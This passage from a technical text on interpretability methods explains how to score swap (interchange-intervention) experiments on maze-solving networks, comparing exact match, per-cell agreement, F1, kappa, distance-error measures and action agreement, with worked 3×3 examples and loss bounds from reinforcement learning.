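and, since $\mathrm{EM} = 1 - F$,

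$$1 - m\varepsilon \;\le\; \mathrm{EM} \;\le\; 1 - \varepsilon$$

When the lower bound is negative, it becomes 0. With 99% of cells correct, the possible scores are:

| Grid | Lowest | Independent errors | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 8×8 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 16×16 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 30×30 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

These bounds are known in multi-label classification, where a program can assign several labels to one item, such as "beach" and "sunset" to a photo. *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) proves them for two standard measures of error. Subset 0/1 loss is 1 if any label is wrong and 0 otherwise, and Hamming loss is the share of labels that are wrong. With cells in place of labels, the exact-match score is 1 minus the average subset 0/1 loss, and per-cell agreement is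 1 minus the average Hamming loss.

Scores from grids of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. A network that scores 0.53 on 8×8 mazes may be as accurate per cell as one that scores 0.91 on 3×3 mazes. Taking the $m$-th root of the score recovers the per-cell accuracy only if errors are independent and equally likely in every cell.

Even the number of cells can be a misleading measure of size. Adding walls that the read-out always decodes correctly increases the number of cells but doesn't change the exact-match score. The score depends on how many cells the read-out can get wrong and how often it gets them wrong together. The researcher should therefore measure the exact-match ceiling directly on unaltered runs of each size, not calculate it from the read-out's per-cell accuracy.

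### Exact match in trained maze solvers

Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, trained a transformer to label every cell of a 30×30 maze. A transformer is a network in which each position gathers information from others through a mechanism called attention. In this one, the same layers alternately update two internal states, L and H. Only the updates to L receive the maze directly, and the answer comes from H.

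After training, the team restricted which cells the updates could attend to, leaving the last H update of each cycle unrestricted. They ran five separately trained copies on the same 1,000 test mazes:

| Attention | Cells correct | Mazes fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 99.0% | 71.0% |
| H limited to a 5×5 window around each cell | 98.6% | 55.4% |
| L limited to a 5×5 window around each cell | 93.8% | 1.6% |
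| L limited to the same number of random cells | 84.6% | 0.0% |

The experiment restricted attention and made no swaps, so it had no source maze. The team compared the output with the maze's true solution rather than a high-level model's prediction. The results still show how much the two measures can differ under the same restriction. When L could see only nearby cells, the network labelled almost 94% of cells correctly but solved hardly any mazes.

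Exact match also barely differs between the last two rows (1.6% and 0.0%), although nearby cells were clearly more useful to L than random ones. With H, the per-cell measure was the less sensitive one. Restricting H lowered it by only 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance, while the share of solved mazes fell by 15.6 points. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that H uses information from further away to coordinate a complete solution.

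The unrestricted network's errors were far from independent. At 99.0% accuracy per cell, independent errors would leave about 0.01% of mazes fully correct, but the network solved 71%. If all 900 cells count, the average maze had 9 wrong cells, and since only 29% of mazes failed, the average failed maze had about 31. With H restricted, the average failed maze had about 28. The restriction therefore made more mazes fail without increasing the number of wrong cells in a typical failed maze. Estimating per-cell accuracy as the 900th root of 0.71 would give 99.96%, an error rate about 25 times too low.

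A similar gap appears when the answer is a list of moves. The Continuous Memory Machine of Regan and colleagues, a recurrent network with separate short-term and long-term memories, takes an image of a 39×39 maze and outputs a route of 100 actions. Each action is one of the four directions or "wait", which pads shorter routes. A maze counts as solved only if all 100 actions are right, including the padding. Averaged over three training runs, the network got 96.3% of actions right and solved 61.6% of mazes. Both figures are test accuracies measured without intervening on the network.

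Individual runs differed widely from the averages. Action accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 99.1%, and the share of solved mazes ranged from 22.8% to 90.7%. Runs with nearly the same action accuracy could also solve different shares of mazes. One run got 97.90% of actions right and solved 71.3% of mazes, while a run of the Continuous Thought Machine, the earlier design on which the new one builds, got 97.93% right and solved 82.0%. The Continuous Thought Machine run failed on fewer mazes but made more errors in each failed maze, about 11 wrong actions compared with about 7.

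### Different best guesses for cells and arrays

When the activations leave a read-out uncertain, its best prediction depends on how the researcher scores it. For example, the frontier contains only the goal at the start of a search. Suppose the activations narrow the goal down to three equally likely cells of a 3×3 grid. Each of the three is then in the frontier with probability 1/3, so a read-out that predicts each cell separately should answer "no" everywhere. This empty frontier always has 8 of 9 cells right but is never an exact match. A read-out that picks one of the three candidates gets the whole array right a third of the time, but each wrong pick makes two cells wrong, so it averages only about 7.7 correct cells.

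Dembczyński and colleagues give the general rule that predicting the most probable value of each label separately minimizes Hamming loss, while predicting the most probable combination of labels minimizes subset 0/1 loss. The two predictions are the same if the labels are independent given the input, or if one combination has a probability of at least one half. Neither condition holds for the three possible goals.

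Using the wrong predictor can lower the score substantially. For yes-or-no labels, the best cell-by-cell guess can fall short of the best achievable exact-match score by almost 0.5. Conversely, the most probable array can fall short of the best achievable per-cell agreement by almost $(m-2)/(m+2)$ for arrays of $m > 3$ cells, which is 0.64 for 9 cells and 0.94 for 64. The team constructed these worst cases for the proof, and the gaps will be much smaller for a read-out that is usually confident in one array.

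In *Multi-label classification*, Wu and Zhu (2020) argue that the conflict is often mild in practice. The earlier analysis assumes that the true probabilities are known and that any predictor is available. With few labels, methods trained to reduce Hamming loss often match or beat methods trained for exact match, even when scored on exact match. Wu and Zhu explain this with upper bounds on a trained predictor's error on new data. Their bound on exact-match error grows in proportion to the number of labels if training targets Hamming loss, but only with the square root of that number if training targets subset 0/1 loss.

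The proof covers kernel methods, an older family of learning techniques, so it is only a rough guide for probes on neural networks. It suggests that training a read-out cell by cell is adequate for a 3×3 grid but more questionable for a 30×30 one. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) offers alternatives designed to overcome the drawbacks of both losses.

In a swap experiment, the ceiling (the decoder's exact-match score on unaltered runs) helps to identify a decoder trained for the wrong target. A decoder that outputs an empty frontier whenever it is unsure will score badly on exact match in unaltered runs as well as swapped ones. If its per-cell accuracy on unaltered runs is high, the researcher can retrain it to predict whole arrays, still using only those runs, before concluding anything about the network.

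## Agreement cell by cell

Exact match gives the same score of 0 to a map with one wrong cell and a map with eight. Per-cell agreement separates them by counting the cells that are right. For the $i$-th swap, on an array of $m$ cells, it is

$$\mathrm{PC}_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{c} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \hat{A}_i(c) = A_i(c) \,\big]$$

with $A_i$ and $\hat{A}_i$ defined as for exact match. The score for a whole experiment is an average over its swaps.

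As with the maze solvers above, average accuracy per cell can be high even when very few arrays are entirely correct. Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023), in *SALSA-CLRS*, trained networks to carry out breadth-first search on random graphs of up to 16 nodes and tested them on larger ones. On random graphs of 1,600 nodes, the best of three designs got 99.2% of nodes right, but the networks got at least one node wrong in almost all of the larger graphs.

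Per-cell agreement also has a weakness that exact match lacks. It gives credit for cells that the swap was never going to change.

### Changed and unchanged cells

In the 3×3 example, the base and source maps share their middle column, so a network whose output doesn't change after the swap still gets 3 of 9 cells right.

The score of a network that ignores the swap depends heavily on the choice of goals. If the cells of a square-grid maze are coloured like a chessboard, each step changes colour. So when the two goals are an odd number of steps apart, every distance switches between odd and even, and no reachable cell keeps its value. When they are an even number of steps apart, cells equally far from both goals keep theirs. On an open 8×8 grid, moving the goal one cell sideways changes all 64 distances, but moving it one cell diagonally across the centre changes only 32, which gives the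 network a score of 0.5. Walls add to the score when the base and source mazes share them, because they hold $\infty$ in both maps.

The remedy is to score the changed cells separately. Let $B_i$ be the high-level model's array at the same point of the unaltered base run. The changed cells are those where the two arrays differ, and the score is the share of them that are right:

$$C_i = \{\, c : A_i(c) \neq B_i(c) \,\}, \qquad \mathrm{PC}^{\,C}_i = \frac{1}{|C_i|} \sum_{c \in C_i} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \hat{A}_i(c) = A_i(c) \,\big]$$

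Both arrays come from the high-level model, so the researcher can determine which cells change before looking at the network. If no cell changes, the score is undefined and the pair is uninformative for this array.

The five imperfect responses to the 3×3 swap score as follows:

| Response | All cells | Changed cells | Unchanged cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong cell | 8/9 | 5/6 | 3/3 |
| Swap ignored | 3/9 | 0/6 | 3/3 |
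| All values doubled | 1/9 | 1/6 | 0/3 |
| Only nearby cells updated | 5/9 | 2/6 | 3/3 |
| Correct map not used | 9/9 | 6/6 | 3/3 |

When all cells are scored, the doubled map scores lower than the map of a network that ignored the swap, even though the doubled map clearly reflects the source goal. When only the changed cells are scored, the doubled map scores slightly higher, which is the right order. The local update's score falls from more than half to a third, because three of its five correct cells were already correct before the swap. The last response still has a perfect score, as it did under exact match.

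Wrong cells that still hold their old base values, as in the local update, suggest that the new map has not reached them. In the doubled map, four of the five wrong changed cells hold a number that neither map has at that position. The fifth, at the bottom right, holds the base value because twice the source value happens to equal it there.

The unchanged cells still need their own score, since a swap can damage them. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a different kind of test, in which language models read a grid and a list of operations and predict the final grid. In one case, GPT-5.4 Mini made every required change but left out a value that should have stayed, so a score on changed cells alone would have been perfect.

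Damage of this kind can also hide a real response. After 16 operations, MiniMax M2.5's valid answers got 46.3% of the changed cells right, where copying the initial grid gets none, but they also got wrong about a quarter of the cells that should have kept their values. The two effects nearly cancelled, so the answers had 64.3% of all cells right on average, close to the 62.3% that copying would have got on the same problems.

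They can cancel because per-cell agreement is a weighted average of the two parts. Writing $U_i$ for the unchanged cells,

$$\mathrm{PC}_i = \frac{|C_i|}{m}\,\mathrm{PC}^{\,C}_i + \frac{|U_i|}{m}\,\mathrm{PC}^{\,U}_i$$

The weights come from the mazes and say nothing about the network.

Giving both parts equal weight does not remove the difficulty. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests methods for finding where a language model stores facts about things such as cities. If a method has found the activations that hold a city's continent, copying them from a run about Tokyo into a run about Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia but still answer that people in Paris speak French. The benchmark's main score is the average of Cause, the share of answers that correctly change, and Iso, the share that correctly stay the same.

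By that formula, an intervention with no effect scores about 50%, with 0 for Cause and 1 for Iso, as long as the two cities differ in the attribute. Copying the full representation scored only about 40%. The best method reached 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new sentence templates, so the useful part of the scale is much narrower than 0 to 100%. Huang and colleagues also found that intervening on a larger part of the activations generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. A search array would probably show the same trade-off if an alignment map included too many activations, and the researcher would see it only by looking at both scores. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still treats Cause and Iso separately on the same benchmark.

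### Sparse arrays

As on the 3×3 grid, an empty answer can score very well on a larger frontier. For example, an open 8×8 grid might have the base goal in the top left corner and the source goal in the top right. The researcher swaps the whole search state (the distance map and the frontier) after level 4 and reads the frontier one level later. The correct frontier is a diagonal of 6 cells, so a network that marks no cells is right on 58 of 64, or about 0.91.

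Scoring only the changed cells helps less here than it did for distances. The base run's frontier at this level has 6 cells, none shared with the source's, so 12 cells should change, 6 switching on and 6 switching off. The empty answer is correct on the 6 that should switch off, so it scores 0.5.

The usual solution is to ignore the cells that are correctly empty. Let TP be the number of frontier cells that the decoded array marks, FP the number of other cells that it marks by mistake, and FN the number of frontier cells that it misses. Then

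$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of marked cells that belong to the frontier, and recall is the share of the frontier that the network marked. F1 combines them into one number. Jaccard overlap is the number of cells that are both marked and in the frontier, divided by the number that are either or both.

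Five possible decoded frontiers give these scores, including two further measures explained below:

| Decoded frontier | Cells right | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.91 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Base frontier | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Half the correct cells | 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
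| 4 correct cells, 2 wrong | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Correct frontier plus next level | 0.89 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The last frontier contains every cell it should, but it scores lower than an empty one on the share of cells that are right. It scores higher on every other measure that is defined for both.

Precision and recall are the most useful pair for diagnosing errors. The third and fourth frontiers have the same F1, but one network misses cells and the other puts some in the wrong place. These mistakes also affect a search differently. An extra cell can give the cells behind it distances that are too short. A missed cell often does no harm on an open grid, because its neighbours in the frontier still reach the next level, but in a corridor it stops the search.

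F1 or Jaccard is suitable when the researcher needs one number for a small set. The choice between them matters little for a single array, since Jaccard equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, so the two always rank arrays in the same order. Minder and colleagues likewise choose the metric by task, reporting accuracy per node for breadth-first search but F1 for a task in which the network has to select a set of nodes, no two of which are linked.

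Both measures need a rule for the end of a search, when the correct frontier is empty and an empty answer gives 0/0. Counting that as 1 is reasonable. Both measures also penalize timing errors heavily. A network one step behind would still show the 5 cells of level 4, none of which are in level 5, so it would score 0, the same as a network that ignored the swap. Comparing the decoded frontier with the levels before and after the correct one distinguishes the two cases.

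Macro F1 computes F1 once for each label and averages the results. With two labels, the empty answer gets 0 for "frontier" and 0.95 for "not frontier", which average to about 0.48, so a score near one half is little evidence of agreement. The measure works better for arrays with several labels, such as a parent array with a direction in each cell. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses macro F1 for its Sokoban probes because most squares are labeled "never".

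Balanced accuracy instead takes the share of correct answers for each label and averages those shares. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, use it for a transformer that learns to find rewards in mazes that branch like a tree. In a full maze, the agent should turn left or right at only 6 of 127 places, all on the route from the root to the reward. Answering "not on the route" everywhere would be correct at 121 places but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. For frontiers, balanced accuracy penalizes extra cells only lightly. The frontier with an added level scores 0.94, because only 7 of the 58 empty cells are wrongly filled.

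The remaining column of the table is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cells that are right, and $p_e$ is the share expected if the decoded array's labels were randomly shuffled among its cells. An empty answer always gets a kappa of 0, because shuffling its cells doesn't change it. Kappa is useful when arrays differ a lot in how many cells are occupied, because $p_e$ adjusts for that.

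But kappa does not correct for unchanged cells. In the 3×3 example, the base and source maps each contain one 0, two 1s, three 2s, two 3s and one 4, so $p_e$ is $19/81$, or about 0.23. A network that ignores the swap has $p_o = 3/9$ and a kappa of 0.13. The score is above zero because the base map resembles the source map more than a random arrangement of the same numbers would. On the six changed cells alone, the network's agreement is 0, which shows that the swap had no effect.

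### Distances or only their order

Unlike a frontier cell, which is either right or wrong, a distance can be wrong by a little or a lot, and there is no standard way to score it. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022), a collection of 30 algorithms for networks to learn, leaves out tasks with numerical outputs because scoring them is ambiguous and may depend on how a network represents numbers. For example, two earlier studies of shortest-path lengths used different measures, one with binary numbers and the other with floating-point numbers. The benchmark includes shortest-path algorithms but scores the chosen edges rather than the path lengths.

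A researcher who claims that a network stores a distance map can't avoid the numbers in this way. Four measures are common. Mean absolute error is the average size of the error. A tolerance works as it did for exact match, but on one cell at a time. Correlation measures how closely the decoded values follow a straight line when plotted against the correct ones. Rank correlation does the same after replacing each value with its position in the order from smallest to largest. Tied cells share a position.

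| Response | Mean absolute error | Within 1 step | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong cell | 0.11 | 9/9 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Swap ignored | 1.33 | 3/9 | 0 | 0 |
| All values doubled | 2.00 | 3/9 | 1 | 1 |
| Only nearby cells updated | 0.89 | 5/9 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Correct map not used | 0 | 9/9 | 1 | 1 |

The doubled map has the largest error of the five but a perfect correlation. As with exact match, whether the map passes depends on whether the hypothesis is about the distances themselves, values proportional to them, or only their order. The choice of measure determines which of these claims the researcher tests.

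The next step of the algorithm can help show whether the network still counts in ones on the doubled map or now counts in twos. Suppose the network normally works by repeatedly setting each cell except the goal to one more than its lowest neighbour. After one sweep of the doubled map, the cells beside the goal should drop from 2 to 1 if the network still counts in ones, and stay at 2 if it now counts in twos.

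Agreement on order is also a weak claim if the researcher accepts either sign of correlation, because the measure then cannot distinguish breadth-first search from value iteration. Away from the goal, values fall as distances rise, so a map whose rank correlation with the distance map is 1 has a rank correlation of −1 with the value map. Rank correlation over the whole map also includes many pairs of distant cells that the agent never compares. Checking the order of neighbouring cells only is stricter. The map with one wrong cell has a rank correlation of 0.99 but puts only 10 of its 12 neighbouring pairs in the right order, because the wrong corner ties with both of its neighbours.

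The tolerance has to be smaller than the change the swap should cause, or an informative pair can become uninformative. If the goal moves by one cell, for example, every distance changes by exactly 1. A network that the swap doesn't affect then gets every cell wrong under exact comparison but every cell right with a tolerance of one step.

Mean absolute error has a similar problem on value maps, where it depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Fang and Rajan decoded values from their network in 5×5 grids, defining the value of a cell $d$ steps from the reward as $\gamma^d$. The error was lowest at $\gamma = 0.4$. But at that $\gamma$, a cell three steps from the reward has a value of only 0.064, so a decoder that output 0 for every cell at least that far away would be off by at most 0.064 on each.

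At $\gamma = 0.8$, the error was as low as 0.04 in the final layer, which is still about the difference between the values seven and eight steps from the reward. The decoder also did better when its target used the straight-line distance to the reward instead of the number of steps. Diagonally next to the reward, the straight-line target is 0.73 and the step-count target is 0.64, but the two are identical in the reward's row and column. Fang and Rajan concluded that the network had learned the layout of the grid rather than a value for each cell that could guide its moves. They decoded ordinary runs without swapping anything, but the same problem could arise in a swap experiment. A low error supports a distance map only if it is clearly lower than the error for plausible alternatives.

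An error measure also needs a reference point, since it has no fixed value for failure. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, used two on a task where a language model completes a sentence with one of two names. They measured the squared error in the difference between the model's scores for the names. When the variable being tested was the position of the repeated name, the error was 16.19 with no swap, 5.87 with a swap of a random part of the activations, and 2.20 to 2.29 with the trained methods, so the random swap achieved most of the improvement.

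When the variable was the identity of the repeated name, the swap should not have changed the answer. Doing nothing therefore had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and no method could improve on it by that measure. The squared error still differed, at 5.39 for doing nothing and between 2.08 and 3.26 for the trained methods. For the 3×3 swap, the equivalent reference point is the error of 1.33 from ignoring the swap.

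### Where the errors are

An average over cells does not show where the errors occur. An error map does, by giving each cell the share of swaps after which it is wrong. The count should include only the swaps in which that cell changes:

$$e(c) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, c \in C_i} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \hat{A}_i(c) \neq A_i(c) \,\big]}{\big|\{\, i : c \in C_i \,\}\big|}$$

Without this restriction, a cell that rarely changes looks reliable even if the network never updates it. If the goals differ between pairs, grouping cells by distance from the goal is often more informative than grouping them by position.

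The choice of grouping matters for the network that updates only nearby cells. When cells are grouped by distance from the source goal, the share of wrong cells in each group is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which has no obvious pattern. When they are grouped by distance from the agent, it is 0, 0, 2/3 and 1. One swap is not nearly enough to establish a pattern, but the same result over hundreds of swaps would be strong evidence that the update is local.

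Plotting agreement against distance from the goal can reveal a search that stops early. On an open 8×8 grid with the goal in a corner, 36 cells are at most seven steps away. A network that computes these correctly and never reaches the others scores 36/64, or 0.56, the same as a network that gets 56% of cells right at every distance. In the plot, the first network shows perfect agreement up to seven steps and none beyond, while the second shows a flat line. The researcher can test whether the first network's search stopped early by running one more iteration, which should add the seven cells at distance 8.

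Fang and Rajan found a limit of this kind in their tree mazes, where the decoded value was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward. They argue that this range is too short to guide the agent through the whole maze. They also tracked how well they could decode whether a remembered step lay on the route to the reward. Accuracy improved in earlier layers for the steps nearest to the reward and farthest from it, and in later layers for those in between, an order that an average over all steps would have hidden. They take this order as a sign that the network joins up the route outwards from the reward, since the steps in between require it to combine the most information.

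Errors can also depend on the type of maze. The network that got 99.2% of nodes right on random graphs of 1,600 nodes got only 55.6% right on Delaunay graphs of the same size, which, like mazes, can be drawn without crossing lines. This may be because routes can be much longer in a large Delaunay graph than in a large random one. Plotting accuracy against distance from the start would test this explanation. If it is right, accuracy at the same distance should be similar on both types of graph.

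Some of the pattern may come from the read-out. Without making any swap, Fang and Rajan found that the error in decoding the agent's position in the 5×5 grid was smaller in the corners than in the interior. An error map therefore needs a ceiling, like the other scores, and this is the same map for unaltered runs. Comparing the two maps shows where to look for the swap's effect, such as a cell where the error rate rises from 2% to 20%. A cell with a 20% error rate in both maps is little evidence about the swap.

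## Agreement on the next move

Action agreement compares the network's move after a swap with the move that the high-level model predicts after the same swap. Unlike exact match and per-cell agreement, it does not need a decoded array. Of the scores for search arrays, it is the closest to ordinary IIA.

For the $i$-th swap, let $a_i$ be the predicted move, $\hat{a}_i$ the network's move, and $a_i^{\text{base}}$ the high-level model's move in the unaltered base run. Then

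$$D = \{\, i : a_i \neq a_i^{\text{base}} \,\}, \qquad \mathrm{AA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \hat{a}_i = a_i \,\big]$$

If $D$ contained every pair, this would be IIA with the move as the output. Restricting $D$ to pairs whose predicted move changes matters a lot in mazes. Suppose the agent is in a corridor of a maze with only one route between any two cells, with 90% of the other cells beyond one end and 10% beyond the other. Two randomly placed goals lie in the same direction $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. A network that solves the maze but is unaffected by the swap would therefore match 82% of the predictions over all pairs and none over $D$. An agent in a dead end has only one move, so the predicted move cannot change and the pair is never in $D$, whatever the goals are.

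Failures on $D$ are of two kinds, which are worth reporting separately. In the 3×3 example, the predicted move is to the right. If the network still moves left, as in the base run, the swap did not affect its choice. If it moves down, the swap changed its choice without making it act on the source goal.

Most networks output a probability for each move. Taking the most probable move avoids adding random errors to the score, but it hides smaller effects. Suppose the predicted move is right, and a swap raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.45 while left stays at 0.5. The swap still counts as a failure under action agreement. The average probability of the predicted move, a measure similar to the one Mini and colleagues reported for their maze network, would show the change.

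### Different arrays, same move

The main weakness of action agreement is that many arrays lead to the same move. In the 3×3 example, there are $5^9 = 1{,}953{,}125$ ways to fill the grid with numbers from 0 to 4. The cell on the right is the lowest of the three beside the agent in 468,750 of them, and only one of these is the source map.

Three of the five imperfect responses pass: the map with a wrong corner, the doubled map and the local update. The ignored swap and the correct but unused map both fail, and action agreement gives the same result for each because both end in a move to the left.

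Testing the same pair of goals with the agent in other cells covers more of the map. The doubled map still passes. The local update would fail from some cells if its five outdated entries stayed outdated. In the bottom right corner, for example, the agent should go up, but the cells above and to the left are tied at 3. But a network that updates whichever cells are near the agent would correct those entries once the agent was there, so it would make the right move from every position without ever holding a complete source map.

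### How much error a move can tolerate

An error in the map matters to the agent only if it changes which move looks best. The value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the cell it leads to. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) defines the action gap as the difference in value between the best move and the second-best.

Let $g$ be the gap, $Q$ the correct value of a move and $\hat{Q}$ an estimate that is off by at most $e$. For the best move $a^*$ and any other move $a$,

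$$\hat{Q}(a^*) - \hat{Q}(a) \;\ge\; \big(Q(a^*) - e\big) - \big(Q(a) + e\big) \;\ge\; g - 2e$$

The best move therefore still looks best if every error is less than half the gap. Farahmand proves this for two moves in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*. The same subtraction works for any number of moves, since every other move is at least $g$ behind the best.

On a distance map of a square-grid maze, each neighbour is either one step nearer the goal or one step further away, so the margin between good and bad neighbours is always 2. Errors of less than 1 in each cell can therefore never make the agent choose a worse move.

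On a value map, the margin shrinks with distance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best move from a cell $d$ steps from the goal is worth $0.9^{d-1}$ and a move away from the goal is worth $0.9^{d+1}$. The gap is $0.19 \times 0.9^{d-1}$:

| Steps from the goal | Action gap | Errors in cell values are harmless below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 0.026 | 0.014 |

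The last column is half the gap divided by 0.9, because the agent discounts the next cell's value once. The column applies to an agent that knows the rewards exactly. An error of 0.05 in every cell can change the move only when the agent is nine or more steps from the goal. Action agreement on a value map may therefore fall with distance even if the map's errors are equally large everywhere.

Larger errors do not always change the move. The doubled map is off by 2 in two of the cells beside the agent, but both errors make the wrong moves look worse.

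The gap also depends on whether the agent can walk into a wall and stay where it is. If it can, then in the source run, bumping into the top edge once before going right is worth 0.9, compared with 1 for going right immediately, so the gap falls from 0.19 to 0.1. Bellemare and colleagues propose a different update for value iteration that values a move that leaves the agent in place as if the agent would keep repeating it. Bumping into the edge forever is worth 0, so the gap returns to 0.19.

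They prove that their update keeps the best moves and never narrows the gap. A network using it would make the same moves as one running ordinary value iteration and end with the same value for each cell. The difference would appear only in an array with a separate value for each move in each cell, so the update rule could not be identified even from a perfect score for action agreement.

### What a wrong move costs

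Farahmand points out that choosing the wrong move loses little value when the gap is small. Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which an agent can either eat cake for an immediate reward or abstain. Eating carries an even chance of leaving the agent permanently in a bad state, and the example is set up so that abstaining is better by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. An error of $\varepsilon$ can lead the agent to eat cake at every opportunity, but the total loss is only $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$, or about $1.8\,\varepsilon$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

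Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, give a limit that holds for any task of this type, not just this example. If every entry of a value map is within $\varepsilon$ of its correct value and the agent always takes the move that looks best, then from any starting cell

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where the loss is the difference between the discounted reward that the agent collects and the most it could have collected.

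To see why, let $L$ be the greatest loss at any cell. At that cell, the agent's move looked at least as good as the best one. The values of the two next cells were each off by at most $\varepsilon$ and are discounted by $\gamma$, so the choice itself loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. From the next cell onward, the agent loses at most $L$, also discounted by $\gamma$. So $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L$, which gives $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound holds however the agent breaks ties. If the errors are in the values of moves instead of cells, the bound becomes $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

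With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is $18\,\varepsilon$. An error of 0.05 per cell allows a loss of 0.9, nearly the full value of a cell beside the goal, and an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 0.18. Singh and Yee warn that when the only aim is to reach a goal, an agent with even a small loss may never reach it. A cell 18 steps from the goal has a value of only 0.17, so the bound alone does not rule out an agent that starts there and wanders forever.

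The action gap gives a better guarantee in this case. Errors of 0.01 can't change the best move anywhere within 23 steps of the goal, so an agent that starts there will take a shortest route.

Both results infer good moves from an accurate map, but the reverse does not follow. Farahmand ran value iteration on a chain of 500 states with $\gamma = 0.95$. The error in the values fell by about 5% per iteration, while the loss from acting on them fell by about 9%, so the behaviour became nearly optimal well before the values were accurate. A network could therefore make the predicted move after a swap while its value map is still far from finished.

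Low action agreement is also ambiguous, because the network may run the right algorithm on noisy numbers. Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, used randomly generated decision problems to measure how often a procedure chose the same moves as one acting on exact values. When they added noise to the inputs of value iteration, its accuracy dropped substantially. They then tested a network that had learned to imitate value iteration using a long list of numbers for each state instead of a single value. The network was not perfect without noise, but it soon did better than value iteration as the noise in both their inputs increased. These were ordinary accuracy tests without swaps. The equivalent check in a swap experiment would be to add noise to the high-level model's map, of the size seen in the read-out, and count how often the model's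 move changes.

### Ties and sets of acceptable moves

If the agent is in the centre of the 3×3 source maze, going up and going right are equally good. Such ties are common on open grids. With the goal in a corner of an open 8×8 grid, 49 of the other 63 cells have two best moves, so dropping every tied pair would remove most of the test. In a maze with only one route between any two cells, there are no ties.

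The alternative is to accept any of the best moves. The researcher should then count a pair as informative only if its two sets of best moves have nothing in common, as with goals in opposite corners. If the agent is in the centre, the best moves are up and left for a goal in the top left, and up and right for a goal in the top right, so a network that ignores the swap and goes up would pass. Accepting more moves also makes it easier to pass by luck. An agent that moves at random passes half the time when two of the four moves are acceptable.

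As with parent arrays, only one answer counts as correct if the hypothesis includes a tie-breaking rule. The researcher can often find the network's rule from unaltered runs. The path-channel study by Taufeeque and colleagues shows a Sokoban level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. At first, the channels for both directions were about equally active at the box. The channels suppress one another, and their weights slightly favour down, so only the route that starts downward remained after two steps. When the team removed the weights linking the two directions, both routes stayed active. The high-level model should therefore break this tie by choosing down.

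*Emergent World Representations* had already used sets of acceptable moves in 2022 to score its edits to Othello-GPT. Each edit changed one tile of the encoded board, and the acceptable moves were those legal on the new board. If there were $N$ legal moves, the error was the number of illegal moves among the network's $N$ most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them.

They tested 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable in legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. The average error was 0.12 for the reachable boards and 0.06 for the unreachable ones. Without an edit, the network's predictions differed from the new legal moves by 2.68 and 2.59 on average. A score that only counted correct predictions would have looked good even without an edit, since many moves are legal on both the original and edited boards.

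The researchers took as many predictions as there were legal moves, so each wrongly included move displaced a legal one. Every imperfect case therefore has an error of at least 2, which means that at most 6% of the reachable boards and 3% of the unreachable ones had any error. Because the researchers supplied the number of legal moves, the method does not test whether the network can determine it. The figures are for the starting layer that worked best on these boards.

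### Whole routes

Following the agent for more than one step tests more of the map. On an open 8×8 grid, an agent that starts in a corner compares two cells for its first move. If it follows two edges to the opposite corner, it compares 27 of the 64 cells. But it never compares cells far from the route, and the doubled map still produces a perfect route.

A single swap may not affect the whole route. A network without memory computes its activations afresh at every step, so the swap can affect only one move. A network with memory may keep the swapped map for a while or correct it against the base maze, as the maze solvers with recall did. To test the whole route, the researcher can repeat the swap at each step, using a source run in which the agent is in the same cell. If the researcher swaps only once, the high-level model has to include any correction the algorithm would make.

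One wrong move can also make the rest of a route hard to score. It puts the agent in a different cell, so its later moves no longer match the predicted route even if they are correct from there. Requiring the full route to match is therefore very strict. To learn from the later steps, a researcher can use the high-level model to make a new prediction from each cell the agent reaches.

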